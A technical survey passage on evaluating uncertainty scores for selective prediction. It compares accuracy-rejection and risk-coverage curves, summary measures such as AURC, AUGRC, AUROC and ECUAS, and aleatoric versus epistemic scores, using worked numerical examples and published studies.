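Khallaf and Sharoff trained their classifier on paragraphs that people had graded by difficulty. On held-out paragraphs from the same collection, rejecting the 10 per cent with the lowest top-class probability raised the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall and averages over the two classes, from 0.81 to 0.85. With nothing rejected, the classifier scored only 0.68 on encyclopedia articles and 0.67 on Spanish news. The gains from rejection on these texts were smaller and less stable, and some uncertainty scores made the result worse. Scores based on distance from the training examples varied most. Scores that average several runs of the network, each with random parts switched off, performed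 comparatively well.

The scores that did best on the original collection didn't reliably do best on the new texts, so an in-domain comparison is a poor guide to which score to deploy. It's unclear how general this is, because the study used one type of network on a two-class task, and several of the test sets changed the language and the kind of text at the same time.

Images show a similar pattern. Rabanser and Papernot tested a classifier on small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, and found that its curve fell further below its oracle curve as the corruption grew stronger. The comparison with the oracle matters because a drop in base accuracy would lower the curve even if the score ordered the items as well as before. They also report a wider gap for a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital outside its training data.

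The curve also doesn't show how well the threshold was chosen. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) studied decision models built on language models, and checked in 27 tests whether the error rate of the accepted decisions stayed below a target. When the threshold was set only on data like the training data, the error rate exceeded a 20 per cent target in 8 of the 27 tests. The paper also combined one risk score with different rules for setting the threshold. Two of these rules had the same area under the risk-coverage curve, 0.0948, because the score ranked the items in the same order. At a 5 per cent target, however, one rule accepted 50.1 per cent of the items and exceeded the target in 6 tests, while the other accepted 1.4 per cent and never exceeded it.

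### Condition 5: enough items remain

When a high rejection rate leaves only a few items, a difference of five points between two curves means little. If 20 items remain and 18 are right, the retained accuracy is 0.90, but the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99. Even if all 20 are right, the interval extends down to 0.83. With 1,800 right out of 2,000, it would run from about 0.89 to 0.91.

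The interval also assumes that the operator fixed the threshold before looking at the results. If the operator tries many thresholds and keeps the best, it may look good by luck. *ShiftGuard* handles this by making the test for each threshold stricter. If a single threshold is fixed in advance, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most 5 per cent requires at least 59 kept items with no errors. *ShiftGuard* allowed for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, which raises the requirement to 171. With 250 labelled images for this purpose, neither the distance score nor a combination of distance with two confidence scores could meet the 5 per cent target. With 1,000 images, the entropy score met the target and accepted 84.8 per cent of the test images, with an observed error rate of 2.05 per cent.

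Comparing two scores by separate intervals around their curves wastes information, because it ignores that both scores rank the same items. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) instead draws many random samples from the test images with replacement (bootstrap resampling) and computes the difference between the scores on each sample. An image that is hard for every score then affects both sides of the comparison.

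### Condition 6: rejecting one item leaves the others unchanged

The curve uses predictions that the model made before any were rejected, so it is reliable only if rejecting one prediction leaves the others unchanged. This condition can fail for a program that reads handwriting letter by letter and uses each letter to guess the next. After reading a "q", the program expects a "u". If it withholds the "q", it has less information and may misread the next letter, which the curve still counts as correct. If a person fills in the missing letter, later predictions may improve instead, and the curve would understate the benefit of rejecting. The condition routinely fails for agents.

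### Why the oracle curve is usually out of reach

The oracle ordering uses the labels, but a real score is computed from the input alone. Where the label is partly random, two identical inputs can have different labels, and no score can rank the wrong prediction as more uncertain than the correct one. De Jong and colleagues mention imperfect annotations as a source of this noise, along with recordings in which a disconnected lead has destroyed the signal.

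Suppose a classifier always chooses the more probable of two labels. That label is certain on half the inputs and right 80 per cent of the time on the other half, so the base accuracy is 0.90. The oracle curve reaches 1.00 once 10 per cent of the inputs are rejected. If the best possible uncertainty score rejects the same number from the noisy half, accuracy rises only to (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8)/0.9, or 0.91, and it reaches 1.00 only when half of all inputs are rejected. Plotting this score against the oracle therefore makes it look poor, even though no score could do better.

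### What the gap to the oracle consists of

For any curve, the gap to the oracle at coverage c splits exactly into two parts:

gap = (oracle accuracy − best attainable accuracy) + (best attainable accuracy − actual accuracy).

The best attainable accuracy is the accuracy a proper score would give for the same predictions. The first bracket is zero if the labels contain no randomness. Rabanser and Papernot call the second bracket the ranking error, and it is the only part caused by the score.

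Their main theorem bounds the gap by a sum of five terms: the ranking error, label noise among the kept items, the model's limits (how much less often it is right than the best possible classifier on those items), sampling error, and a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the data. The sampling term shrinks with the square root of the test set's size. Using the number of kept items would be more realistic, because that number determines the noise at high rejection rates.

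The theorem needs a correction because its term for the limits of the model, as printed, compares the model's chance of being right with the probability of class 1. If class 1 has a probability of 0.2 and a classifier always predicts it, the gap at 20 per cent coverage is 0.8, but the bound is only 0.2. Comparing the model's chance of being right with the probability of the more likely label repairs the inequality. But the terms for label noise and the limits of the model alone then add up to the error rate of the kept items, which is never smaller than the gap. So the five terms are a useful list of causes, but their sum doesn't show how much of the gap each one explains. Rabanser and Papernot themselves say that the terms interact and that it is hard to attribute the gap to any one of them.

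The experiments vary one cause at a time. On an artificial data set of two interlocking half-moons, adding noise or replacing a small neural network with a linear classifier lowered the curve. On a standard data set of small photographs in 100 classes, larger networks had curves closer to their oracle curves. Temperature scaling improved calibration there but left the gap to the oracle curve largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most.

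Rabanser and Papernot also tested two sizes of Gemma 3, an open language model, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Averaged over all coverage levels, the gap was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. They attribute this difference to label noise, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the difference suggests, because they sorted the questions by how far people and language models agreed on the answers. The "noisy" quarter therefore presumably includes questions that have a clear answer but are hard for models. For those questions, a better score could in principle close the gap.

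A more direct way to look for ranking errors is to train a second, small network to predict where the classifier goes wrong. If it predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the classifier's internal features contain information about errors that the score leaves out. In these tests, the second network improved little on the score for an easy set of photographs with 10 classes. On the set with 100 classes, it improved much more when the score was the top probability, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly at all when the score came from an ensemble. The tests measured improvement by squared error, which also falls when calibration improves, so a gain doesn't by itself prove that the ranking was wrong.

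### A probabilistic reference curve

If the oracle is an unreasonable standard, the natural replacement is the curve that would result if the stated uncertainties were accurate. Pernot (2022) argues for this standard in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, which deals with numerical predictions in chemistry that each come with a standard deviation. The paper's curve shows the root-mean-square error that remains after removing the predictions with the largest stated uncertainty.

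A curve matches the oracle only if the sizes of the errors follow the order of the stated uncertainties exactly. Even correct uncertainties don't achieve this, because a prediction with a standard deviation of 5 will often be nearly right by luck. Pernot notes that valid uncertainties have a correlation of only about 0.5 with error size.

Pernot builds a reference curve by assuming that the stated uncertainties are correct. Each simulation draws an artificial error for every prediction, from a distribution with mean zero and the stated standard deviation, and builds a curve from these errors. Repeating the simulation, 500 times in Pernot's examples, gives an average curve and a band that contains 95 per cent of the simulated curves. If the real curve falls well outside the band, the stated uncertainties don't describe the real errors.

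On 1,000 artificial data points with correct uncertainties, the real curve followed the reference, while the oracle fell to zero far below it. Pernot then examined a model's predictions of diffusion in materials, using 2,040 data points. The distance between the real curve and the reference was 9.5, far above the limit of 1.1, which only 5 per cent of simulated data sets would exceed. Adjusting the uncertainties with another group's calibration method reduced the distance to 1.5, still above the new limit of 0.91. The real curve came no closer to the oracle, because the adjustment left most of the ordering unchanged.

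Comparing the curve with the reference therefore shows whether the uncertainties are calibrated, which the curve alone cannot show. The reference depends only partly on the assumed shape of the error distribution. With root-mean-square error, the average reference curve is the same for every shape Pernot tried. Only the width of the band changes, and it is wider for heavy-tailed errors.

The same construction works for a classifier that outputs probabilities, if each simulated prediction is correct with probability equal to its confidence. The average reference curve is then the mean confidence of the kept items. The overconfident classifier from earlier has a confidence of 0.99 on seven correct items and 0.95 on three errors, so its reference curve starts at 0.978, while its real curve starts at 0.70. The curve of the classifier with a constant confidence of 0.7 lies exactly on its reference,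 but its score is useless for choosing what to reject, so a plot with this reference also needs the random curve.

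## Reducing the curve to one number

A comparison of 13 uncertainty scores on six data sets produces 78 curves, and many of them cross. Researchers usually reduce each curve to the area under it to sort the scores from best to worst. The area depends on both the model's base accuracy and how well the score ranks its predictions. Most alternatives were first proposed to separate these two factors or to combine them better.

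### The area under the curve

The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) is the curve's average height. For n test items,

AUARC = (A(0) + A(1) + … + A(n − 1)) / n,

where A(k) is the retained accuracy after k rejections. An operator who picked a rejection rate at random would get this accuracy on average. For the ten predictions tabulated earlier, the accuracies are 0.700, 0.778, 0.750, 0.857, 0.833, 0.800 and then 1 four times. They add up to 8.718, so the AUARC is 0.872. The oracle curve has an area of 0.935 and the random curve 0.70.

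The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over the same points, so lower is better. With 0/1 loss it equals 1 − AUARC, or 0.128 here, so any flaw in one measure also applies to the other. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls AURC the most prevalent summary of a whole curve.

Base accuracy enters the area directly. With a base accuracy of a and a perfect ranking, the curve is the oracle curve, which reaches 1 at a rejection rate of 1 − a. For a large test set, its area is

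∫ a/(1 − r) dr (from 0 to 1 − a) + a = a − a ln a.

A model that is 80 per cent accurate and ranks its errors perfectly therefore has an AUARC of 0.979. A model that is 98 per cent accurate and has a random uncertainty score has a flat curve and an AUARC of 0.98, so the model with the useless score is marginally better by this measure. The two curves are very different despite their similar areas. The 98 per cent model is more accurate until about 18 per cent of inputs are rejected. At higher rejection rates the 80 per cent model is more accurate, and it has no errors left once 20 per cent are rejected.

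People choosing a complete system want the number to reflect accuracy, but those testing uncertainty estimates want to remove the effect of accuracy, which they commonly try to do in one of three ways.

### Excess area and the prediction rejection ratio

The excess AURC is the AURC minus the AURC of the oracle curve with the same base accuracy. For the ten predictions it is 0.128 − 0.065, or 0.063. A perfect ranking has an excess of zero, whatever the accuracy.

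The correction gives the oracle an excess of zero at any accuracy, but a random score's excess still depends on the model's accuracy, a. It equals −a ln a, which is 0.020 at 98 per cent accuracy and 0.179 at 80 per cent. If a good score on the less accurate model closes three quarters of the gap between random and oracle, its excess is still 0.045, more than twice that of a random score on the more accurate model. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, also found that the excess area remains sensitive to accuracy.

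The prediction rejection ratio divides the area between the actual curve and the random curve by the area between the oracle curve and the random curve, so it is 1 for the oracle and 0 for random rejection. A negative value means that errors tend to have lower uncertainty than correct predictions.

The ratio depends on which curve is used to calculate it. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) assume that a person or some other source answers the rejected items correctly, and they plot the remaining errors as a share of all items. On this plot, random rejection gives a straight line from the base error rate down to zero, and the oracle, which rejects all the errors first, gives a steeper straight line. The ratio for the ten predictions is 0.62 on this plot and (0.872 − 0.70)/(0.935 − 0.70), or 0.73, on the accuracy-rejection curve. Readers therefore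 need to know which curve each paper used before comparing their ratios.

Neither version shows how accurate the model is. Malinin and colleagues tested a single network and an ensemble of 100 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The ensemble had a slightly better ratio, 0.868 compared with 0.846. It also had a lower error rate, 6.2 per cent compared with 8.0, which the ratios do not reflect.

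### The AUROC of errors

The AUROC of errors is the fraction of pairs, each with one error and one correct prediction, in which the error has the lower confidence. It does not use the curve of retained accuracy. The ten predictions contain three errors and seven correct predictions, which form 21 pairs. The error in tenth place has lower confidence than all seven correct predictions, the one in eighth place than six, and the one in fifth place than four. The AUROC is therefore 17/21, or 0.81.

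Malinin's ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it is the same measure as AUROC on another scale. In the example it is 13/21, or 0.62. Galil and colleagues point out that it is also Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which psychologists have long used to measure how well people's confidence tracks whether they are right.

Researchers disagree about whether AUROC can be used to compare models that make different predictions. Galil and colleagues used it to compare 523 image classifiers, arguing that it evens out differences in accuracy. Their example is two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95 per cent of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95. Model B is right 40 per cent of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who follows only the predictions B makes with 0.6 confidence never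 loses. AUROC is 1 for B and 0.5 for A, while AURC ranks A first.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, built an opposite case. They took a network with 95.3 per cent accuracy on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and made a worse version by changing its 300 least confident correct predictions into errors, which lowered accuracy to 92.3 per cent. The worse version is not more accurate than the original at any threshold, so nobody should choose it. Its AUROC nevertheless rose from 0.937 to 0.981, because the new errors all had low confidence and were easy to tell apart from confident correct predictions. AURC correctly got worse, rising from 0.0044 to 0.0061.

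Judging training methods by AUROC alone could therefore favor a method that makes a model less accurate. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, compare this practice to measuring two systems on different data sets, because each model's own mistakes determine which items count as errors. Their objection and Ding's example seem decisive against using AUROC alone to choose between models. Galil's use of AUROC is easier to defend because the stated aim was to study ranking, and accuracy was reported separately.

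These difficulties disappear when the predictions are the same. Ding and colleagues prove that, at equal accuracy, one score's risk-coverage curve is at least as good as another's everywhere if and only if its ROC curve is too. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore rank the scores differently only if the curves cross.

### How AURC weights confident errors

AURC and AUROC disagree about crossing curves because AURC gives far more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. An error at rank t, counting from the most confident item, is among the kept items whenever at least t are kept. It adds 1/t to the selective risk when exactly t are kept, 1/(t + 1) when one more is kept, and so on. Its total contribution to AURC is

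(1/n) · (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/n).

In the example, the errors at ranks 5, 8 and 10 contribute 0.085, 0.034 and 0.010 to the AURC of 0.128 (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). The error at rank 5 accounts for two thirds of the total.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding weight for an unlimited population. The loss on an item has weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of all items with lower confidence. The weights average 1. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, one at the 90th percentile 2.3, and one at the 99.9th percentile 6.9.

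Moving the three errors shows the effect. With errors at ranks 4, 9 and 10, the AUROC is still 17/21, but the AURC rises to 0.141. Moving them to ranks 6, 7 and 9 lowers the AUROC to 16/21 but improves the AURC to 0.134. The second ordering has more pairs in the wrong order, but its first error comes later.

A single image can noticeably change AURC, even in a large test set. Moving one error from last to first place among 10,000 items adds about 0.001. The undamaged network in the experiment by Ding and colleagues had an AURC of 0.0044, so this change would raise it by more than a fifth.

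Very confident errors are also the most likely to be labelling mistakes. Traub and colleagues compare two uncertainty scores on CIFAR-10, each with its own trained classifier. The first system had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC, but the second had the better AURC. Four confident errors, out of 446, produced the first four peaks in the first system's risk curve. In both systems, the confident errors were on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

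### Generalised risk and AUGRC

Traub and colleagues trace the problem to the denominator of selective risk, which is the number of errors among accepted items divided by the number of accepted items. This ratio is the right quantity for a patient who has just received an automatic diagnosis and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. They argue that a benchmark should not average it over thresholds, because a benchmark should measure the risk for every patient who enters the system, including those the system refers to a doctor.

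Their generalised risk divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of items, so it equals selective risk times coverage. In the example, keeping five items means accepting one error, so the selective risk is 1/5 and the generalised risk is 1/10. Generalised risk never falls as coverage grows, and a confident error cannot cause a spike at the left end of the curve.

The area under this curve is the AUGRC. It is the average share of items that are both wrong and accepted, and it has a closed form for 0/1 loss:

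AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

If we draw two items at random, the first term is half the probability that one is an error, the other is correct, and the error has the higher confidence. The second term is half the probability that both are errors. For the ten predictions, the first term is 4/21 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.040 and the second is 0.09/2 = 0.045, for a total of 0.085. The total would be 0.045 for the oracle and 0.15 for a random confidence score.

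An error's weight in AUGRC grows in proportion to its rank, counted from the least confident item, so the most confident error counts about twice as much as one in the middle. Moving one error from the least to the most confident position among 10,000 items raises AUGRC by 0.0001, a tenth of the change in AURC. AUGRC also gets worse for the damaged network of Ding and colleagues. The formula gives about 0.0039 for the original network and 0.0043 for the version with 300 extra errors.

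For a single predictor, a is fixed, so by the formula AUGRC is a decreasing linear function of AUROC. A researcher who compares uncertainty scores on one frozen classifier will therefore get the same ranking from either measure. Switching to AUGRC matters when the predictions differ, as they do with ensembles or with training methods that change the classifier.

AUGRC still depends on base accuracy, by design. The model with 98 per cent accuracy and a random score has an AUGRC of 0.010, against 0.020 for the model with 80 per cent accuracy and a perfect ranking. The two have almost the same AURC, so accuracy has even more influence on AUGRC in this case.

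Traub and colleagues support their choice with five requirements for a summary measure. It should respond to both accuracy and ranking, improve when one improves and the other stays fixed, measure ranking by the number of pairs in the wrong order, and work with any uncertainty score and any loss. AURC fails the second and third. But the requirements treat AUROC as the right measure of ranking, so AURC fails them partly by definition. An operator who keeps only the most confident tenth of cases has good reason to care more about errors near the top of the ranking. The evidence about mislabelled images is a stronger argument because it doesn't depend on accepting the requirements.

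### Do the rankings of methods change?

To see whether the choice of measure matters in practice, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 uncertainty scores on six image data sets by both measures. They averaged the ranks over 500 bootstrap samples of each test set so that the order would not depend on a few images. The top three scores differed between the two measures on five of the six data sets. Statistical tests showed that each measure's ranking was stable, which suggests that the differences come from the measures rather than sampling noise.

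Part of the change in rankings comes from how the methods were tuned. The main comparison tuned the settings of several methods separately for each measure, so the two rankings sometimes compared different trained models. On BREEDS, a data set of object photographs, one entropy-based score moved from seventh place by AURC to second by AUGRC. When both measures were applied to the same tuned models, it moved only from first to second. With shared settings, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which methods were in the top three on the original test sets of only two of the six data sets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

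Some methods still move several places in the ranking when the measure changes. On CIFAR-10 with shared settings, a score that a network learns during training rose from eighth to third, and on BREEDS the entropy of the prediction averaged over several randomised runs fell from fifth to ninth. The choice of measure can therefore decide which method a paper recommends, though probably less often than the headline figure suggests.

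### Estimating the area

Any test set gives only an estimate of the area for the whole population. Zhou and colleagues show that this estimate is biased in small samples because the usual calculation gives too much weight to errors among the least confident items and too little to errors among the most confident. A good ranking has most of its errors among the least confident items, so a small sample tends to make it look worse than it is. The oracle in the ten-item example has an AUARC of 0.935, while the formula for an unlimited population gives 0.950 at the same accuracy.

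The bias vanishes as the sample grows. Zhou and colleagues proved that the error shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n), so going from 100 items to 10,000 reduces the bound by a factor of about seven. They also divided test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 items and compared the estimates with the value for the full set. The ordinary estimate approached that value as the batches grew. SELE, an approximation that Franc and colleagues proposed because it is easy to optimise, was consistently too low, and doubling it usually made it too high. SELE still worked as a training objective. Fine-tuning one network on it lowered AURC on CIFAR-10 from 0.050 to 0.045, the same improvement as with the more accurate estimate.

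*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* shows that pooling predictions across rounds of cross-validation, a choice many readers would overlook, can change the size of an ensemble's advantage over a single network. The average AURC over five rounds was 0.0045 for the single network and 0.0022 for the ensemble, a reduction of about half. With pooled predictions, the values were 0.0072 and 0.0020, a reduction of nearly three quarters.

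The range of integration can also change how methods rank. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, tried to reproduce Zhao's method for spotting wrong answers from language models, which checks whether the model's uncertainty about the final answer falls at every step of its reasoning. Cochran compared this yes-or-no signal with the uncertainty at the last step alone, using four models and two sets of mathematics problems. By AUROC, the simpler last-step score was better in all eight combinations. By the area under the risk-coverage curve, it was better in six or seven, depending on the integration range, which Zhao's paper doesn't state. A yes-or-no score is especially sensitive to this range because it fixes only two points on the curve, and the rest depends on how the software fills it in.

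Even AUGRC has more than one discrete version. The trapezoid rule, starting from zero coverage, gives 0.085 for the ten predictions and matches the closed form. A plain average over the ten coverage levels gives 0.100.

An AURC above the maximum for its error rate indicates a faulty calculation. With an error rate of e, the worst ranking puts every error ahead of every correct answer and has an AURC of e − e ln e. Estienne and colleagues tested a language model whose answers to trivia questions had an error rate of 0.231, for which the maximum is about 0.57. They report a higher AURC, 0.673, for the confidence that the model stated in words. Stated confidences often take only a few values, so the excess may come from how ties or the curve's left end were handled.

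### A fixed operating point

All these areas average over some rejection rates that a particular operator would never use. An alternative is to report one point on the curve, either the risk at a chosen coverage or the largest coverage that meets a required accuracy.

Galil and colleagues show that a classifier can have the better area under the curve and still fail to reach a required accuracy. They compared two image classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better overall accuracy and better AURC, but its accuracy on the inputs it retained did not exceed 95 per cent at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95 per cent at every coverage below one half, so a hospital or factory that requires 95 per cent can use only that model.

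When an application requires a particular operating point, one can also check whether it is achievable before comparing uncertainty scores. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, do this using the height of the oracle curve, which is base accuracy divided by coverage. They asked eight small language models to diagnose patients from their symptoms, and for ultra-rare diseases the first suggestion was right at most 4.6 per cent of the time. Even with a perfect ranking, the models would therefore be right on at most 46 per cent of the cases kept at 10 per cent coverage. No uncertainty score could reach a target of 50 per cent at that coverage unless the model itself improved.

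Passing the check does not guarantee high accuracy at the chosen coverage. Exomiser, a program that ranks candidate genes, was right on 13.3 per cent of the ultra-rare cases, so a confidence measure that ranked its correct answers first would have given perfect accuracy at 10 per cent coverage. With the gap between its two highest scores as the confidence measure, its accuracy at that coverage was 29.0 per cent.

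Single points on the curve also have weaknesses. In the Pap smear study, the ensemble made no errors until coverage reached 72.8 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent for the single network. Each figure depends on the position of one image, the most confident error. Developers of general methods also rarely know what accuracy or coverage future users will need, which is the main argument for averaging over the curve. Galil and colleagues and Traub and colleagues both suggest a compromise, taking the area over only the range of coverage that could matter.

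### Explicit costs

Chow's cost of rejection, c, offers another way to choose between the models. Let an error cost 1. The 80 per cent model with a perfect ranking can reject exactly its errors, at an average cost of 0.2c per item. The 98 per cent model with a random score does best by accepting everything, at an average cost of 0.02, unless c is below 0.02. The first model has the lower average cost whenever c is below 0.1, which means an error costs more than ten rejections.

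| Measure | 98% accurate, random score | 80% accurate, perfect ranking | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUARC (higher is better) | 0.980 | 0.979 | First, barely |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.020 | 0 | Second |
| AUROC of errors (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 | Second |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.010 | 0.020 | First |
| Average cost at c = 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.010 | Second |
| Average cost at c = 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.040 | First |

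No single area can give the right answer in both of the last two rows. The average cost at a given rejection rate is the generalised risk plus c times that rate, so averaging it over all rates gives AUGRC + c/2. Ranking by AUGRC is therefore the same as ranking by average cost for an operator who picks the rejection rate at random. An operator who knows c would instead choose the rate that minimises the average cost.

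Estienne and colleagues propose a family of measures, called ECUAS, for operators who do choose but whose costs the developer doesn't know. Each user has some rejection cost c and applies Chow's rule to the answer's stated probability of error, u. The measure averages the resulting cost over a range of values of c. In the simplest case, with many possible answers, all values of c between 0 and 1 count equally. Users with c below u reject the answer and pay c, and the others accept it and pay 1 if it is wrong. The average is

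u²/2 + (1 − u) · error,

where "error" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The published version doubles this, and it then equals the error rate plus the Brier score of the confidence, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

A parameter n sets the weight given to each rejection cost. The case above is n = 1. At n = 0, low rejection costs get the most weight, and the penalty for a wrong answer given with near certainty is almost unlimited. Estienne and colleagues recommend this setting where accepted errors would have severe consequences. As n grows, the measure approaches the plain error rate.

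ECUAS depends on calibration, unlike any of the areas. Of the two classifiers from the discussion of calibration, the overconfident one that ranks its errors perfectly has an AUARC of 0.935, and the one with a constant confidence of 0.7 has an AUARC of 0.70. But with n = 1 and many possible answers, the constant classifier has the better (lower) ECUAS, 0.510 against 0.571 for the overconfident one. At n = 0 the gap widens, to 0.661 against 0.921.

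AURC and ECUAS show the same disagreement in real systems. For the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 455 trivia questions, AURC was 0.024 with confidence stated in words and 0.025 with the probability of the generated text. ECUAS at n = 0 differed much more and in the opposite direction, at 0.462 for the stated confidence and 0.272 for the text probability.

The choice of which result to believe depends on who sets the threshold, because ECUAS assumes that users take a stated confidence at face value. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not suit an operator who finds the threshold by experiment and doesn't need confidences that can be read as probabilities.

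## Which kind of uncertainty the curve rewards

An accuracy-rejection curve is based on errors, which both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty produce. A high curve for an epistemic score is therefore doubtful evidence that the score measures epistemic uncertainty, though researchers tend to read it that way. Many methods return a separate score for each kind of uncertainty, and researchers often draw a curve for each.

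With 0/1 loss, the chance of an error splits exactly into two parts. For a given input, let p(y) be the true probability of label y, ŷ the model's prediction and y* the most probable label. Then

1 − p(ŷ) = [1 − p(y*)] + [p(y*) − p(ŷ)].

The term [1 − p(y*)] is the aleatoric part, the error rate of the best possible predictor. The term [p(y*) − p(ŷ)] is the regret, the amount by which the model's error rate exceeds that predictor's. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat regret as the quantity that common epistemic scores estimate. A proper score, which gives the highest possible curve, ranks inputs by the sum of the two terms. A score for total uncertainty therefore has an advantage over an accurate score for either part alone.

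### A coin and a rare input

Suppose a test set has 100 items. For 80 of them the model had plenty of training data, and it is always right. Ten are tosses of a fair coin. The model has learned that the coin is fair, predicts heads every time and is right on five. The last ten are rare inputs, unlike anything in the training data. Each has a definite label, but the model gives two labels equal probability, picks one, and happens to be right all ten times. The base accuracy is 0.95.

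An accurate epistemic score is high for the rare inputs and zero for the coins, since the model has nothing left to learn about the coins. Rejecting the rare inputs removes ten correct predictions and none of the five errors, so accuracy falls to 85/90, or 0.944. An aleatoric score is high only for the coins. Rejecting them raises accuracy to 1, so the epistemic score has the worse curve even though it describes both groups correctly.

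Part of this is luck. A model that picks between two equally likely labels should be right about half the time, which would make the base accuracy 0.90. Rejecting either group of ten would then raise accuracy to 0.944. The epistemic curve would stay at that level because its score is zero for both the coins and the easy items. The aleatoric curve would stay there too, because its score doesn't separate the rare inputs from the easy ones. Rejecting by total score, which is 0.5 for both groups, would remove every error after 20 rejections. Over many rare inputs, the accuracy lost by rejecting lucky guesses therefore averages out, but the epistemic score still loses accuracy by keeping the coins.

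The example also shows that mixing some aleatoric uncertainty into an epistemic score can raise its curve without making it a better measure of epistemic uncertainty. A score labelled "epistemic" that measured total uncertainty would have a higher curve than an accurate epistemic score.

### Curves for separate types of uncertainty

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, compared two ways of getting a separate score for each kind of uncertainty from random forests of ten trees. The Bayesian approach averaged the trees' predictions. The other used a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions. They built this set by letting each tree's prior weight halve or double. They trained on 70 per cent of each data set, tested on the rest and averaged the curves over 100 runs.

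The Bayesian and credal approaches had almost identical curves for total uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, a credal measure based on how many labels remain plausible did better than the Bayesian score. Shaker and Hüllermeier took this result as evidence that the credal measure is a reasonable measure of epistemic uncertainty, but a measure that partly reflected aleatoric uncertainty could also have done better. Scores obtained by subtraction, such as the highest entropy in the credal set minus the lowest, did poorly.

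In other experiments the type of score made little difference. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, studied tasks whose labels have a natural order, such as credit ratings. They trained ensembles of ten gradient-boosted tree models on 23 data sets and computed total, aleatoric and epistemic versions of six measures. On the data sets they plotted, accuracy rose steadily with rejection for every measure, and the three versions gave "highly correlated curves". They concluded that all the measures quantify the different types properly, but the curves don't support this, because three copies of a single score would also have produced three rising curves.

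One likely reason the curves are so similar is that the estimates are correlated. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used a different method to estimate each type of uncertainty and still found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the estimates in one model. The two types can be highly correlated even when a method separates them correctly, since a model may make most of its avoidable mistakes on ambiguous inputs. Paplhám and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the true aleatoric and epistemic components on a set of photographs with many human labels per image.

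*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. It defines each type of uncertainty as a distance. Aleatoric uncertainty is the distance from a predicted distribution to the nearest certain prediction, and epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between two distributions in the credal set. Total uncertainty is the worst-case distance from the set to a certain prediction. The table gives the paper's average areas under the accuracy-rejection curve over 64 data sets, in per cent.

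| Score | Area, up to 10 classes (59 data sets) | Steps where the curve doesn't fall | Area, more than 10 classes (5 data sets) | Steps where the curve doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 89.2 | 77.6% | 92.9 | 90.0% |
| Total | 88.6 | 73.2% | 91.0 | 79.8% |
| Epistemic | 86.8 | 64.6% | 89.8 | 69.0% |

The epistemic score comes last, as the coin example suggests, but the aleatoric score is slightly ahead of the total one. This lead, 0.6 points on the 59 data sets, may be chance, or it may come from the definition of total uncertainty, which is a worst case over the ensemble rather than an estimate of the error rate. Suppose nine of ten models give a label probability 1 and the tenth gives it 0.5. The average chance of error is 0.05, but the worst-case total is 0.5. If all ten models instead give the label probability 0.6, the chance of error and the total are both 0.4. The total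 score would therefore reject the first prediction before the second, even though the first is safer. The aleatoric score, which here uses the lowest value in the credal set, is 0 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so it ranks them correctly. The advantage of total uncertainty therefore belongs to scores that estimate the chance of error, which not every score called "total uncertainty" does.

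### When accuracy falls

An epistemic score can also produce a curve that turns downward. Damke and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*, classified the nodes of networks, such as papers linked by citations or products that people buy together. Their model mixes each node's prediction with those of its neighbours. On three of six data sets, accuracy dropped at high rejection rates when they ranked nodes by mutual information, the entropy-based measure of disagreement between plausible predictions. This means the model was less accurate on the nodes with the lowest epistemic scores than on nodes with somewhat higher ones.

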